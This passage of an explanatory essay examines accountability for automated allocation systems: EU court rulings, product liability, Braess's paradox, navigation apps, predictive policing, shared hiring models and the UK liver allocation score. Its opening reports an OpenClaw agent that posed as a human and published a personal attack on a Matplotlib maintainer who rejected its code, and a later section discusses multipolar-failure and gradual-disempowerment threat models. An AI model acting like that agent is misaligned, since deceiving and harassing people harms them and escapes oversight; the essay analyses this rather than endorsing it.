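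Its test case was OpenClaw, an open-source agentic system. After a maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular Python software library, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had a human-seeming identity, and its operator remained unidentified for more than a week. The researchers detected 17 of the 20 conditions using three public sources. They acknowledge that the number may be high partly because they chose an unusually autonomous system.

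They did not apply the questions to infrastructure. The last column of this table applies five of them to a courier dispatch engine like those DoorDash and Meituan run.

| Question | OpenClaw, according to Nguyen and colleagues | Courier dispatch engine |
|---|---|---|
| Is a specific person accountable for bad outcomes? | No, it has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner | The company can appoint someone |
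| Can people tell the system from a human? | No, the agent posed as one | The question hardly arises |
| Can human oversight keep up? | No, the agent published the attack too quickly | Not order by order, but managers can examine patterns |
| Does the formally responsible person have authority to intervene? | No, there is no central off switch | Senior managers do, but support workers may not |
| Does accountability survive pressure to cut costs? | The researchers detected no problem in this non-commercial project | Commercial pressure is likely to be a problem |

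The most difficult feature of the OpenClaw incident was that nobody could identify the operator. The dispatch engine does not have this problem, because the company's name is on the app. But many people still contribute to the engine, it is still opaque and fast, and knowledge of it is still gradually lost as staff leave and engineers retrain models. Software also cannot suffer punishment, but that matters only if someone tries to punish the software instead of the company.

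### Answering for a role and paying without fault

Someone can owe an explanation without being at fault. Bovens's definition of accountability doesn't require proof of fault first. Cooper and colleagues say that a society may choose whom to hold accountable based on their position, their ability to explain or their ability to pay. Reed and colleagues point to the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes individuals inside financial firms responsible for foreseeing and controlling risks.

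Giving someone such a role can also reduce the ignorance the sceptic relies on. A manager who expects a regulator to ask how long couriers wait between orders has a reason to measure it. Under the sceptic's rule, the company had no duty to answer because nobody knew, but the lack of such a duty may have caused that ignorance.

A company might respond by giving the title to someone who has no power to change the system, which Nguyen and colleagues call nominal responsibility. A simple check, based on Davies's rule, is whether the named person could change the objective or only report on it.

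Organisations can also be strictly liable, which means they owe compensation even if the victim cannot prove that anyone behaved badly. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for a range of harms to which many people contribute, and would hold liable whoever is best placed to prevent them. That party then bears a cost that would otherwise fall on the victim, and has a reason to take more care.

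Jotwell's review of the supply-chain paper notes that the law already has ways to assign liability when several parties contribute to a harm. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, who can then seek a share from the others. Market-share liability divides the cost among firms according to their sales when nobody can tell whose product did the damage, and enterprise liability places the cost on the business as a whole. The reviewer warns that rules aimed at the largest firms may make it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market.

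Reed and colleagues object to making one party fully liable, because that party would have to answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. This objection is serious if liability means blame, but weaker if the aim is to decide who bears a loss, since a company can often insure itself or raise prices more easily than an injured person can absorb the cost.

A company could pay every claim without explaining why its software favoured one group. Cooper and colleagues distinguish the liable party, who compensates the victim, from the accountable party, who answers for what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* similarly warns that focusing only on liability overlooks useful aspects of responsibility.

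### The SCHUFA ruling

A court can also challenge an upstream firm's claim that it decided nothing. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to make their payments. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer whose credit application failed because of a SCHUFA score asked the agency to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase data. The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts significant decisions about people based solely on automated processing.

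SCHUFA argued that it did not make decisions, because any harm came from the independent decisions of whoever used the score, according to National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring*. This is close to the situation the sceptic describes, since the lender who controlled the loan might not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected SCHUFA's argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (Case C-634/21, 2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

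Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out two of the court's reasons. First, the German court had found that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases", so in practice the score decided the matter. Second, the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. If only the lender had counted as making the decision, the firm that knew the logic could have avoided having to explain it, which would have left a gap in protection.

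The court thus located the decision by looking at what usually happened after a low score. The lender did not escape either. As Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, explains, the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender". The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

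The ruling did not establish that this consumer's score was wrong or that he should have received the loan. The prohibition has exceptions, and the CJEU left the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid one. The test also requires evidence of how much the user relies on the score, so it may not cover a lender that gives real weight to other information.

By the same reasoning, a firm that scores job applicants could be making decisions itself if employers almost always reject people with low scores. The ruling is harder to apply to courier dispatch, where the courier with the best score for an order may not get it. Missing out on one order also matters much less than being refused a loan, although a score that determines whether a courier keeps an account could matter as much.

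### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has also revised its rules on compensation for defective products. The new Product Liability Directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers software and AI, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. So as of early October 2026, nobody can yet claim compensation under the new rules for a recent harm.

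EU member states have been slow to prepare for the new product liability rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that about one third of them had published draft bills. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many states were not making progress.

The EU's Product Liability Directive partly addresses the difficulty of assigning responsibility among many contributors, because it makes manufacturers and some other businesses liable regardless of fault. A claimant does not have to find the engineer who made the mistake. The directive also improves access to evidence and, in some circumstances, lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, as Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes. The manufacturer can try to rebut these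 presumptions.

The directive probably does not cover most unfair allocation, however. Inside Privacy lists psychological harm and property damage among the losses people can claim for. Discrimination and purely financial loss appear not to be covered unless they lead to a kind of damage that is.

A software fault that wrongly moved a patient down a kidney waiting list might qualify if the patient's health then suffered. The patient would still have to address whether a kidney would have been available without the fault. The software would not be defective merely because it followed a policy that gave the kidney to someone else. A courier who earned less, or a jobseeker whom software ranked too low for an employer to notice, would probably have to rely on another law, such as one against discrimination.

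## Harms that no single part of the system chose

Product liability law generally requires a defect, but some harms arise when every part of a system works as its builders intended. Each user gets what they asked for, yet the combined result is worse than it had to be. This goes beyond the problem of many hands, because an investigator who traced every contribution might find no mistake. Road traffic is the clearest example, because the effect can be modelled exactly and has been measured on real streets.

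### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that opening a new road can make every journey slower. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, through either A or B. The road from Start to A takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. The other route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order, with 45 minutes from Start to B and T/100 from B to End. Drivers divide evenly, since anyone on the busier route would gain by switching, and every trip lasts

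2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time at all. The first driver to try it gets from Start to End in about 40 minutes, and others follow. Once all 4,000 use it, every trip lasts

4,000/100 + 0 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes.

No driver can save time by switching routes alone. A driver who went back to an old route would spend 40 minutes on the crowded road and 45 on the other, 85 in total.

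A planner who could assign routes could cut the average trip to about 64.7 minutes by sending 500 drivers over the link and 1,750 along each of the old routes. Each of the two roads that can become congested would then carry 2,250 cars and take 22.5 minutes, so the 500 would arrive in 45 minutes and everyone else in 67.5. Selfish routing takes 80 minutes, about 1.24 times the optimal average. *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2002) proved that this ratio, called the price of anarchy, never exceeds 4/3 if travel time on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. The ratio can be higher if roads jam more abruptly.

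The city could have prevented the 80-minute trips by keeping the link closed or charging drivers to use it. Keeping it closed gives up very little, since even the planner's best assignment saves drivers an average of only 19 seconds compared with no link, and achieves this by making 3,500 people's trips two and a half minutes longer. Even in this small network, someone has to decide whether that tradeoff is fair.

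Real cities have seen similar effects. Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway, but some people stop driving when a road closes, so such cases don't isolate the paradox. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) used sensors carried by tens of thousands of Singapore students to estimate that the price of anarchy on their trips to school was between 1.11 and 1.22. The median student's trip took 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the best option available. Many students took the same route every time, so habit probably explains part of the loss. *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017), a related study, cites theoretical work suggesting that worst-case bounds may not reflect how real networks behave.

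### Navigation apps on real streets

Navigation apps usually look for the quickest route for one driver. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* contrasts this with public traffic policy, which takes the whole network into account, and adds that the apps ignore local authorities' traffic plans.

In 2017, navigation apps sent drivers from congested highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, and some residents could not get out of their driveways. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019) describes how people fought back against such traffic. Around 2014, residents in some neighbourhoods reported fake accidents to the apps. Others persuaded their towns to install speed bumps, which slowed the shortcut and made the apps less likely to recommend it. Leonia closed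 many streets to through traffic at commuting times and fined non-residents who used them, and neighbouring towns did the same.

These stories show that apps can harm particular streets, but not whether they make a city's traffic worse overall. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) studied that question in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* by simulating the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and raised the share of drivers following them from zero to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The other drivers took fairly fast routes, with random errors to reflect people's imperfect knowledge of a city.

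As more drivers followed the apps, traffic concentrated on fewer roads. At full adoption, the number of road segments used by at least one car fell by 12 to 14% in Florence, 4 to 7% in Milan and 10 to 14% in Rome. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell as the first drivers adopted an app, but further adoption often brought little benefit or reversed the gain. Rome's emissions rose as much as 9.1% above the level with no app, while Milan's were still about a fifth below that level at full adoption with Google Maps or TomTom routes. TomTom's fuel-saving setting followed the same general pattern, because a route that lowers emissions for one car may not do so when thousands of cars take it.

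The team reproduced the effect on an artificial grid. When all the cars travelled between the same two points, emissions kept falling as more drivers took the fastest route. When two streams of traffic crossed in the middle, the gains levelled off because concentrating drivers on the fastest routes made the streams obstruct each other.

Cornacchia and colleagues think their results probably understate the real effect, because they left out how apps and drivers adapt to one another over time. The results could also overstate it, because they asked the services for routes under typical traffic, whereas a live app can send later drivers away from a road that earlier drivers have filled.

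They also explained why tests on real roads are difficult. A provider sees only its own users, traffic conditions never repeat exactly, and a large experiment raises questions of consent. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes six months of tests that Google has since run in ten large American cities. In each city, the researchers chose about 100 congested road segments and changed the Google Maps algorithm to add a penalty to routes that used them. The app used this version on some days and the ordinary one on others, so the researchers could compare whole cities under both.

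The change altered fewer than 2% of observed trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and by about 0.35% across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars. According to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026), the new routes averaged only about 30 seconds longer than the fastest ones, and the largest speed gain was in Los Angeles, at about 4.6% on the motorway segments chosen there.

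These figures are the best available evidence that routing each driver separately causes harm on real streets. They also suggest that a small adjustment can undo only a modest amount of that harm. Google's own staff carried out the work with university researchers, and a citywide average can hide increased traffic on a residential street.

Google could have prevented some of this congestion with a small change, as its experiment shows. An individual driver could not, and a town that closes its streets may push the cars into the next town. It is less clear whether Google alone should decide who takes the slower road. unwire.hk reports that the company did not disclose whether it had told city governments about the tests. By September 2026, California's legislature had passed AB 2015, which was awaiting the governor's decision. The bill would require the state's transportation agency to study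 how navigation apps affect highways and local roads. Ricardo Olea, a San Francisco traffic engineer, said that apps sometimes send through traffic down residential streets unsuited to it, and that the real remedy for congestion is fewer cars.

### When outputs become inputs

A navigation app changes the traffic it later measures. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general theory of this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

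Suppose an app predicts a delay of θ minutes on a road, and each predicted minute puts off enough drivers to shorten the real delay by ε minutes:

real delay = 10 − εθ.

Each week the company replaces θ with the delay it has just observed. If ε is 0.5 and the first prediction is 5 minutes, the next predictions are 7.5, 6.25 and 6.9, and they settle near 6.7, where the forecast produces the delay it predicts. If ε is 1.5, the next predictions are 2.5, 6.25, 0.6 and 9.1, and the swings keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of models, repeated retraining settles down if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions, which in this example requires ε to be below 1. They also showed that retraining need not settle on the best model available, so a stable, accurate-looking model can still be a poor choice.

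*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) shows how much damage a stable result can do when software allocates patrols among districts. The software learns from the crimes officers discover, which are in the places it sends them.

Take two districts, A and B, and one patrol a day. Let p be A's share of all recorded incidents, and suppose the software sends the patrol to A with probability p. The officers find an incident with probability a if they go to A, and b if they go to B. On an average day,

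new records from A = p × a, and new records from B = (1 − p) × b.

If districts A and B have equal crime, A's expected share of new crime records equals its share of patrols. So if A got 70% of patrols through early bad luck, the new records will appear to justify that 70%. If A has slightly more crime, with a rate of 0.5 compared with 0.4 in B, an even split of patrols produces 56% of new records from A. If patrols are then allocated by share of records, A gets 56% of patrols and produces 61% of the next records, and eventually almost every patrol goes to A.

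Ensign and colleagues proposed filtering the prediction software's data without changing the software itself. In the two-district case, the filter keeps each incident found in A with probability 1 − p and each found in B with probability p. The expected new records become p(1 − p)a and p(1 − p)b, which are in the ratio of a to b for any p. A's share of patrols then settles at 56%, in line with its share of crime. Crimes reported by residents weaken the runaway effect, but Ensign and colleagues found that these reports cannot remove it without such a correction.

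This evidence is less direct than Google's because it comes from a mathematical model and simulations. It is still strong evidence that the mechanism works as described, because the mechanism requires only that the software learn from what patrols discover. A police department or its software supplier could have prevented the harm by recording how likely each patrol assignment was and correcting the data accordingly. Officers could not have noticed the harm from their own work, because each of their reports could be accurate. Recommenders learn from clicks on the items they show, so they can have a similar problem, which researchers have begun to study in experiments on live feeds.

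### When many firms use the same model

A jobseeker wrongly rejected by one employer can usually apply to another, but this helps less if the second employer uses the same software. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when competing firms all rank applicants with the same algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that hiring can get worse when firms share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own assessors. Say two firms hire in turn from the same pool. If both use the algorithm's ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the same list and is exposed to the same errors. If it made its own assessment, it would bring new information and might spot a good applicant whom the algorithm had underrated. Yet each firm may still prefer the algorithm, because it gets a better choice of applicant that way whatever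 the other firm does. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the algorithm to the new road in Braess's paradox, which can slow every driver's journey even though each driver picks the fastest route available.

The applicant's side of the problem is the subject of *Picking on the Same Person* by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022). They compare how often everyone rejects the same person with how often this would happen if the decisions were independent:

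homogenization = observed rate of rejection by all / rate expected by chance.

If three employers each reject half of all applicants independently, one applicant in eight gets three rejections. If they use identical software, half of all applicants get three rejections, four times as many. Each employer's own rejection rate is the same in both cases, so someone checking any one employer would find nothing unusual.

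A high ratio does not by itself prove unfairness, since three hospitals would all be right to turn down a surgeon without a licence. Bommasani and colleagues therefore varied what the models had in common. On public datasets often used in fairness research, more people got a bad outcome from every model when the models shared training data. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for demographic groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss much of it. Results were mixed for systems adapted from one large general-purpose model, because the method of adaptation made a considerable difference. These experiments used benchmark data, so they don't measure how many real applicants have been shut out of a labour market.

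The supplier is in the best position to prevent shared rejection. It may be able to see decisions across its customers and count the applicants they all reject, while each employer sees only its own applicants. Employers could reduce the risk by assessing some applicants in another way, but each would have to pay for this while most of the benefit went to applicants and other firms. A regulator could require the supplier to count the applicants rejected by all its customers.

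### Processes that continue when their participants change

In each of these cases, replacing one participant would change little, because another driver would take the free space on the link and another officer would find crimes in the same district. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, calls processes of this type "robust agent-agnostic processes" and argues that some could threaten humanity's survival.

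His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust, because someone who wanders off will catch up while the others keep going. It is also agent-agnostic, meaning it doesn't depend on who does what, since different people can take the lead. It may be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by persuading that friend alone.

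Critch tells a story about a "production web". Competing companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, faster than people can follow, and become hard to regulate because they supply cheap goods everybody wants. Eventually they use up resources that people need to live. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in a third, banks automate instead of being bypassed. All three versions end the same way, because the competition to increase production rewards whichever company takes the next step in automation.

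He calls that pressure a control loop, a mechanism that keeps the process on course when details change. In his view, making each AI system safe may therefore not be enough, and people may also need to reduce the pressure or create better ways for companies to cooperate. He does not think all such processes are bad, and he advises against treating them as agents.

The stories are thought experiments about agentic systems that bargain with one another, and contain no data. Courier dispatch shows the same pressure on a much smaller scale. If one delivery company gave its couriers more time per order, it could lose customers to a stricter rival, leaving the average courier no better off. A city rule that applied to both companies would avoid this problem.

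### Would aligned systems stop the process?

In the comments under the post, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), asked why a company whose software served its shareholders would go on maximising production after this had stopped benefiting them. He argued that an aligned automated chief executive would explain the danger to the board and help it seek an agreement with other companies. Systems that let their owners die would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, he concluded, so the remedy is to align each system with its owner.

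He also doubted that competition would force people to give up what they value. He estimated that someone who saved 95% of their income while the average was 99% would lose only about half their share of the world's wealth as the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share saved, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, added that a few powerful governments could impose a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn them in time.

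Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined a board that at first meets its automated chief executive regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but it obeys. Every board would like the others to stop skipping these meetings, but they fail to agree. Each system follows its instructions closely enough that its owner keeps it running, but together the systems move away from what the owners want.

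Christiano replied that software that keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting from what the owner really wants is a central example of misalignment. Much of the remaining disagreement seems to depend on how much effort the meetings take. If a small team could correct the software in a few days, boards that skip the meetings are failing to cooperate. But if correction takes a large share of the effort that went into building the software, the technical problem was never solved.

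Braess's example supports part of Critch's case. An app can serve each driver perfectly and still leave all of them with 80-minute trips, so serving each user well does not guarantee a good collective result. Christiano accepted that aligned systems would not automatically be good at bargaining. But the example doesn't show that such losses grow into catastrophes. On roads like Braess's, the loss can never exceed a third of the optimum, and drivers can see that their trips are taking longer and ask the city to close the link. The rest of Critch's case depends on a process whose losses keep growing and whose victims lose the power to object.

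### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer an account of how people might lose that power in *Gradual Disempowerment*. One of the co-authors is David Krueger, who also led the experiments on news recommenders that change their users. The argument does not require any AI system to seize control, and can be set out in five steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests to some extent.
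2. They do so partly because people make deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought to function.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, institutions will need people less, and both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Losses in one area will cause losses in others. Companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to influence politics, for example, and a government that needs fewer taxpayers has less reason to resist.
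5. The combined loss could become irreversible and leave humanity permanently without influence over its future.

The first two steps, which are claims about the present and the past, are plausible. Workers who can strike have won concessions that easily replaced workers have not. But institutions also respond to people who vote and do little paid work, such as pensioners. The second step therefore leaves open how much influence comes from being needed and how much from legal rights. The argument is much weaker if those rights can survive when people are no longer needed.

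The third step is a forecast of how far AI will replace people and what would follow. Shareholders in automated companies would still receive income from them, and citizens could still vote to tax those companies. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, with the fourth step, because wealth and political influence can be used to change the rules on ownership and tax. Feedback of this kind is possible, but no study has measured its strength across a whole society. The strength matters because, in Perdomo's theory, a system is only sure to settle down if the feedback is weak.

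Kulveit and colleagues also argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent a loss of human influence. Christiano's objection applies here too, since people with loyal and capable AI advisers would have help noticing the loss and organising against it. That help would be most useful while governments can still act, so the fifth step depends on people failing to notice the decline or failing to cooperate until it is too late. Nobody has observed a loss of human influence on this scale. The studies of traffic, patrols and hiring show that separate sensible choices can add up to a bad result, but in each case an identifiable organisation could still have changed that result.

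## Explaining one outcome and explaining the pattern

An organisation that could change a bad result usually has to explain it first, and people may ask for three kinds of explanation. Some want to know how the rule works, which the operator can answer by describing the objective, the constraints and the data. Others want to know why one person got a particular result. A regulator or a patient group may want to know why results follow a pattern across many people, such as why couriers in one district get fewer offers. A good answer to one of these questions may not answer the other two.

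### Why one courier got one order

A single allocation is hard to explain because it depends on everyone in the pool. Suppose two couriers are free, two orders are waiting, and the software minimises total travel time.

| | Time to order 1 | Time to order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Courier A | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Courier B | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |

If A takes order 1 and B takes order 2, the total is 4 + 12 = 16 minutes. If they swap, it is 5 + 6 = 11, so A gets order 2, although A is nearer to order 1. Now suppose B is 6 minutes from order 2 instead of 12. The first arrangement then takes 4 + 6 = 10 minutes, which is less than 11, so A gets order 1 even though nothing about A has changed.

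A common way to explain an automated decision is to tell people what change in their own data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that a slightly higher income would have been enough. This works badly for courier A. In the original situation, A would not have received order 1 even when standing at the door of the first restaurant, because 0 + 12 is more than 11. A would have received it by being more than 10 minutes away from order 2, but that would be an odd explanation to give a courier, and the threshold is 10 only because of where B was. An explanation that used only A's data would therefore be incomplete, and completing it would reveal B's position.

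The operator can still investigate a single case by rerunning the calculation with one figure changed, but only if it saved the data on every courier and order in the pool at that moment.

### How the UK scores patients for a liver

Rankings can be easier to explain, because a person's score may depend only on their own data, even though their position also depends on everyone else's. The United Kingdom ranks patients by score when it offers donated livers, but knowing how the score is calculated is not enough to tell who tends to get a liver.

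NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs the system, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. Before then, livers went to regional transplant centres, whose doctors chose the patient. The scheme's software offers most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients anywhere in the country. According to NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aim is to place each organ with the patient most likely to benefit. NHSBT expected this to add years of life and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

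For most adults on the list, the order depends on the Transplant Benefit Score. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to the medical journal *The Lancet*, describe it as a subtraction. Statistical models use seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient to predict how long the patient would live with this liver and how long without a transplant. Both predictions stop at five years, so in effect

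score = expected days of life in the next five years with this liver − expected days of life in the next five years without a transplant.

The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if that patient declines, it goes to the next.

NHSBT could have chosen another objective. The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains that a scheme can favour the sickest patients or those who would live longest after a transplant. The score measures benefit, which is meant to balance the two. According to the Trust, benefit is the hardest of the three goals to check.

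A patient who missed out on a particular liver would still find it hard to learn why. The patient's score depends partly on the donor, so it is different for every liver, and the patient's rank depends on the test results of everyone else on the list. Chance also affects the outcome, because the scheme sends a random tenth of these livers to a separate list for people with conditions that the score does not cover, such as severe itching caused by liver disease. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) counts 491 such livers out of 4,910.

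### Why younger patients scored lower

The five-year limit can reverse the order of two patients. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live 3 more years without a transplant and 40 with one, and a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 15 with. Over a lifetime, the transplant adds 37 years for the younger patient and 14 for the older. Counting only the first five years, it adds 5 − 3 = 2 years for the younger patient and 5 − 1 = 4 for the older, so the older patient gets the liver.

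In 2024 several of the researchers who had written to *The Lancet* published a study of how large this effect was. They calculated scores for patients of the Scottish transplant unit whose disease was severe enough for the waiting list, combining their records with synthetic data. By the usual measures of severity, the younger and older patients were equally ill. The median predictions nevertheless differed greatly:

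| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all of the gap comes from the top row. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the score's five-year limit on predicted survival. About 85% of patients live at least five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a transplant is nearly the same for everybody, and the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without one. This undermines the main argument for the new system, which was that it would take survival after the transplant into account.

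These figures are predictions, but actual waiting times are consistent with them. In August 2023, agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* reported that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. We can't tell from this average how much of the delay the score caused, because younger people tend to have different liver diseases.

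A Birmingham liver specialist told the *Financial Times* in November 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The 2024 study supports a slightly weaker claim. Many younger patients had to be in the most urgent range of illness to reach a score likely to bring an offer, while some older patients could reach that score before they were ill enough to join the waiting list.

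Without this liver, the older patient in the invented example would die within a year, while the younger one has three years to wait for another. That is a reason to favour the older patient if need comes first, but NHSBT had presented the score as a measure of benefit.

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned through official channels that the five-year limit would underestimate the years of life a younger patient stood to gain. The developers had chosen five years because data for longer periods were not readily available. According to Narayanan and colleagues, a 2024 paper by the developers discusses the limit without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

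The warning shows that a careful reader of the rule could predict the pattern's direction. But its size depended on the ages and illnesses of the people on the list, so somebody had to measure it.

### Why cancer patients seldom received an offer

The score's effect on cancer patients was harder to foresee. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the COVID-19 pandemic, patients with liver cancer rarely got a liver through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06) as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or become too ill.

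To find out why, Attia and colleagues simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then added cancer and changed nothing else. This made the patients less likely to receive an offer. The model predicted that they would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer, with a relative effect of about 2.1 for a small tumour and 1.5 for a large one.

The score used one set of models for patients with cancer and another for patients without it, each built from different data. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. The models were simple enough that anyone could read their coefficients, but neither set looked wrong by itself. The fault appeared only when someone switched the same patient from one set to the other.

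A commenter on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues disputed the criticism, citing Raj and colleagues' published reply to the letter. The reply argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and fare poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This may justify a lower priority for some cancer patients, but it doesn't explain why adding a tumour to an otherwise identical patient should lengthen the predicted survival without a transplant.

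The formula was public throughout, and a committee of liver doctors monitored the scheme, but publication hadn't ensured that the people using the score understood it. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, had built an online calculator with his team. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, used it to discover how much her age counted against her, after the health service had repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand the score. Her liver doctors had lacked even basic knowledge of the score.

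### What NHSBT changed

Statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) got unexpected results when they tried to update the models. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper for its liver committee, records an agreement that spring to base part of the calculation on patients who had joined the list between 2013 and 2016, instead of an earlier group. The new estimates took effect about 18 months later, on 4 October 2022. Narayanan and colleagues describe this revision as correcting the bias against cancer patients, and note that it kept the five-year limit.

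In May 2023, after discussion in the monitoring committee, NHSBT also stopped using whether a patient was in hospital to calculate the score. When reports of longer waits for younger patients appeared that August, NHSBT replied that it had to make hard choices to save as many lives as possible.

The evidence on lives saved is more mixed than that reply suggests. Narayanan and colleagues accept that follow-up studies found fewer deaths than under the old system, but they suspect that the score's better measurement of need, or the move to a national list, may explain the improvement. Before the scheme, 10 to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12%. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so comparing results before and after the scheme began shows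 little about the effect of the score itself.

NHSBT opened a formal review of the scheme in 2025. In a joint submission, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked for more weight on years of life beyond the five-year limit and for an independent check of the calculation. They said the weight of each input was still unclear. More than two years after the 2022 revision, they also asked whether the change for cancer patients had worked.

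According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response that September to a draft of the review, the review proposed a score based on need, which could include quality of life, and advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. The review also called for a calculator that patients and doctors could use, and for a way to appeal. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease typically diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, welcomed these proposals but noted that NHSBT had left some agreed changes unimplemented for more than five years.

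Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that implementation would follow, but gave no start date for a new score. Ian Rowe, apparently the co-author of the 2023 letter, is one of the two people leading that work, so a critic from outside the scheme's management may have gained some power to change it.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

European Union law concentrates on explaining individual outcomes. The main ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment found their credit insufficient. The customer asked how the assessment worked, relying on the GDPR right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision.

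The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must therefore describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can tell which personal data it used and how. It does not have to disclose the algorithm, and providing only a complicated formula would not be enough. The judgment suggests that a company might meet the standard by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

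That suggestion suits a credit score that a lender compares with a fixed threshold. For courier A, it would mean advice to be further from order 2, which makes no sense without information about B. A court applying the ruling to an allocation system would have to ask for more for the explanation to be any use in a challenge.

A company can't refuse to explain a result just by claiming a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that believes an explanation would reveal one must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The judgment applies the same procedure to other people's personal data. This could matter more for allocation than trade secrets do, because a result may depend on where another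 courier was or how ill another patient was. A judge could check that reason without disclosing it to the person who asked.

The ruling covers only significant decisions made solely by automated means. Since the SCHUFA case, that category has included some scores, but it probably does not include the assignment of a single delivery. British courts do not have to follow the ruling, so it gives patients in the liver scheme no direct right.

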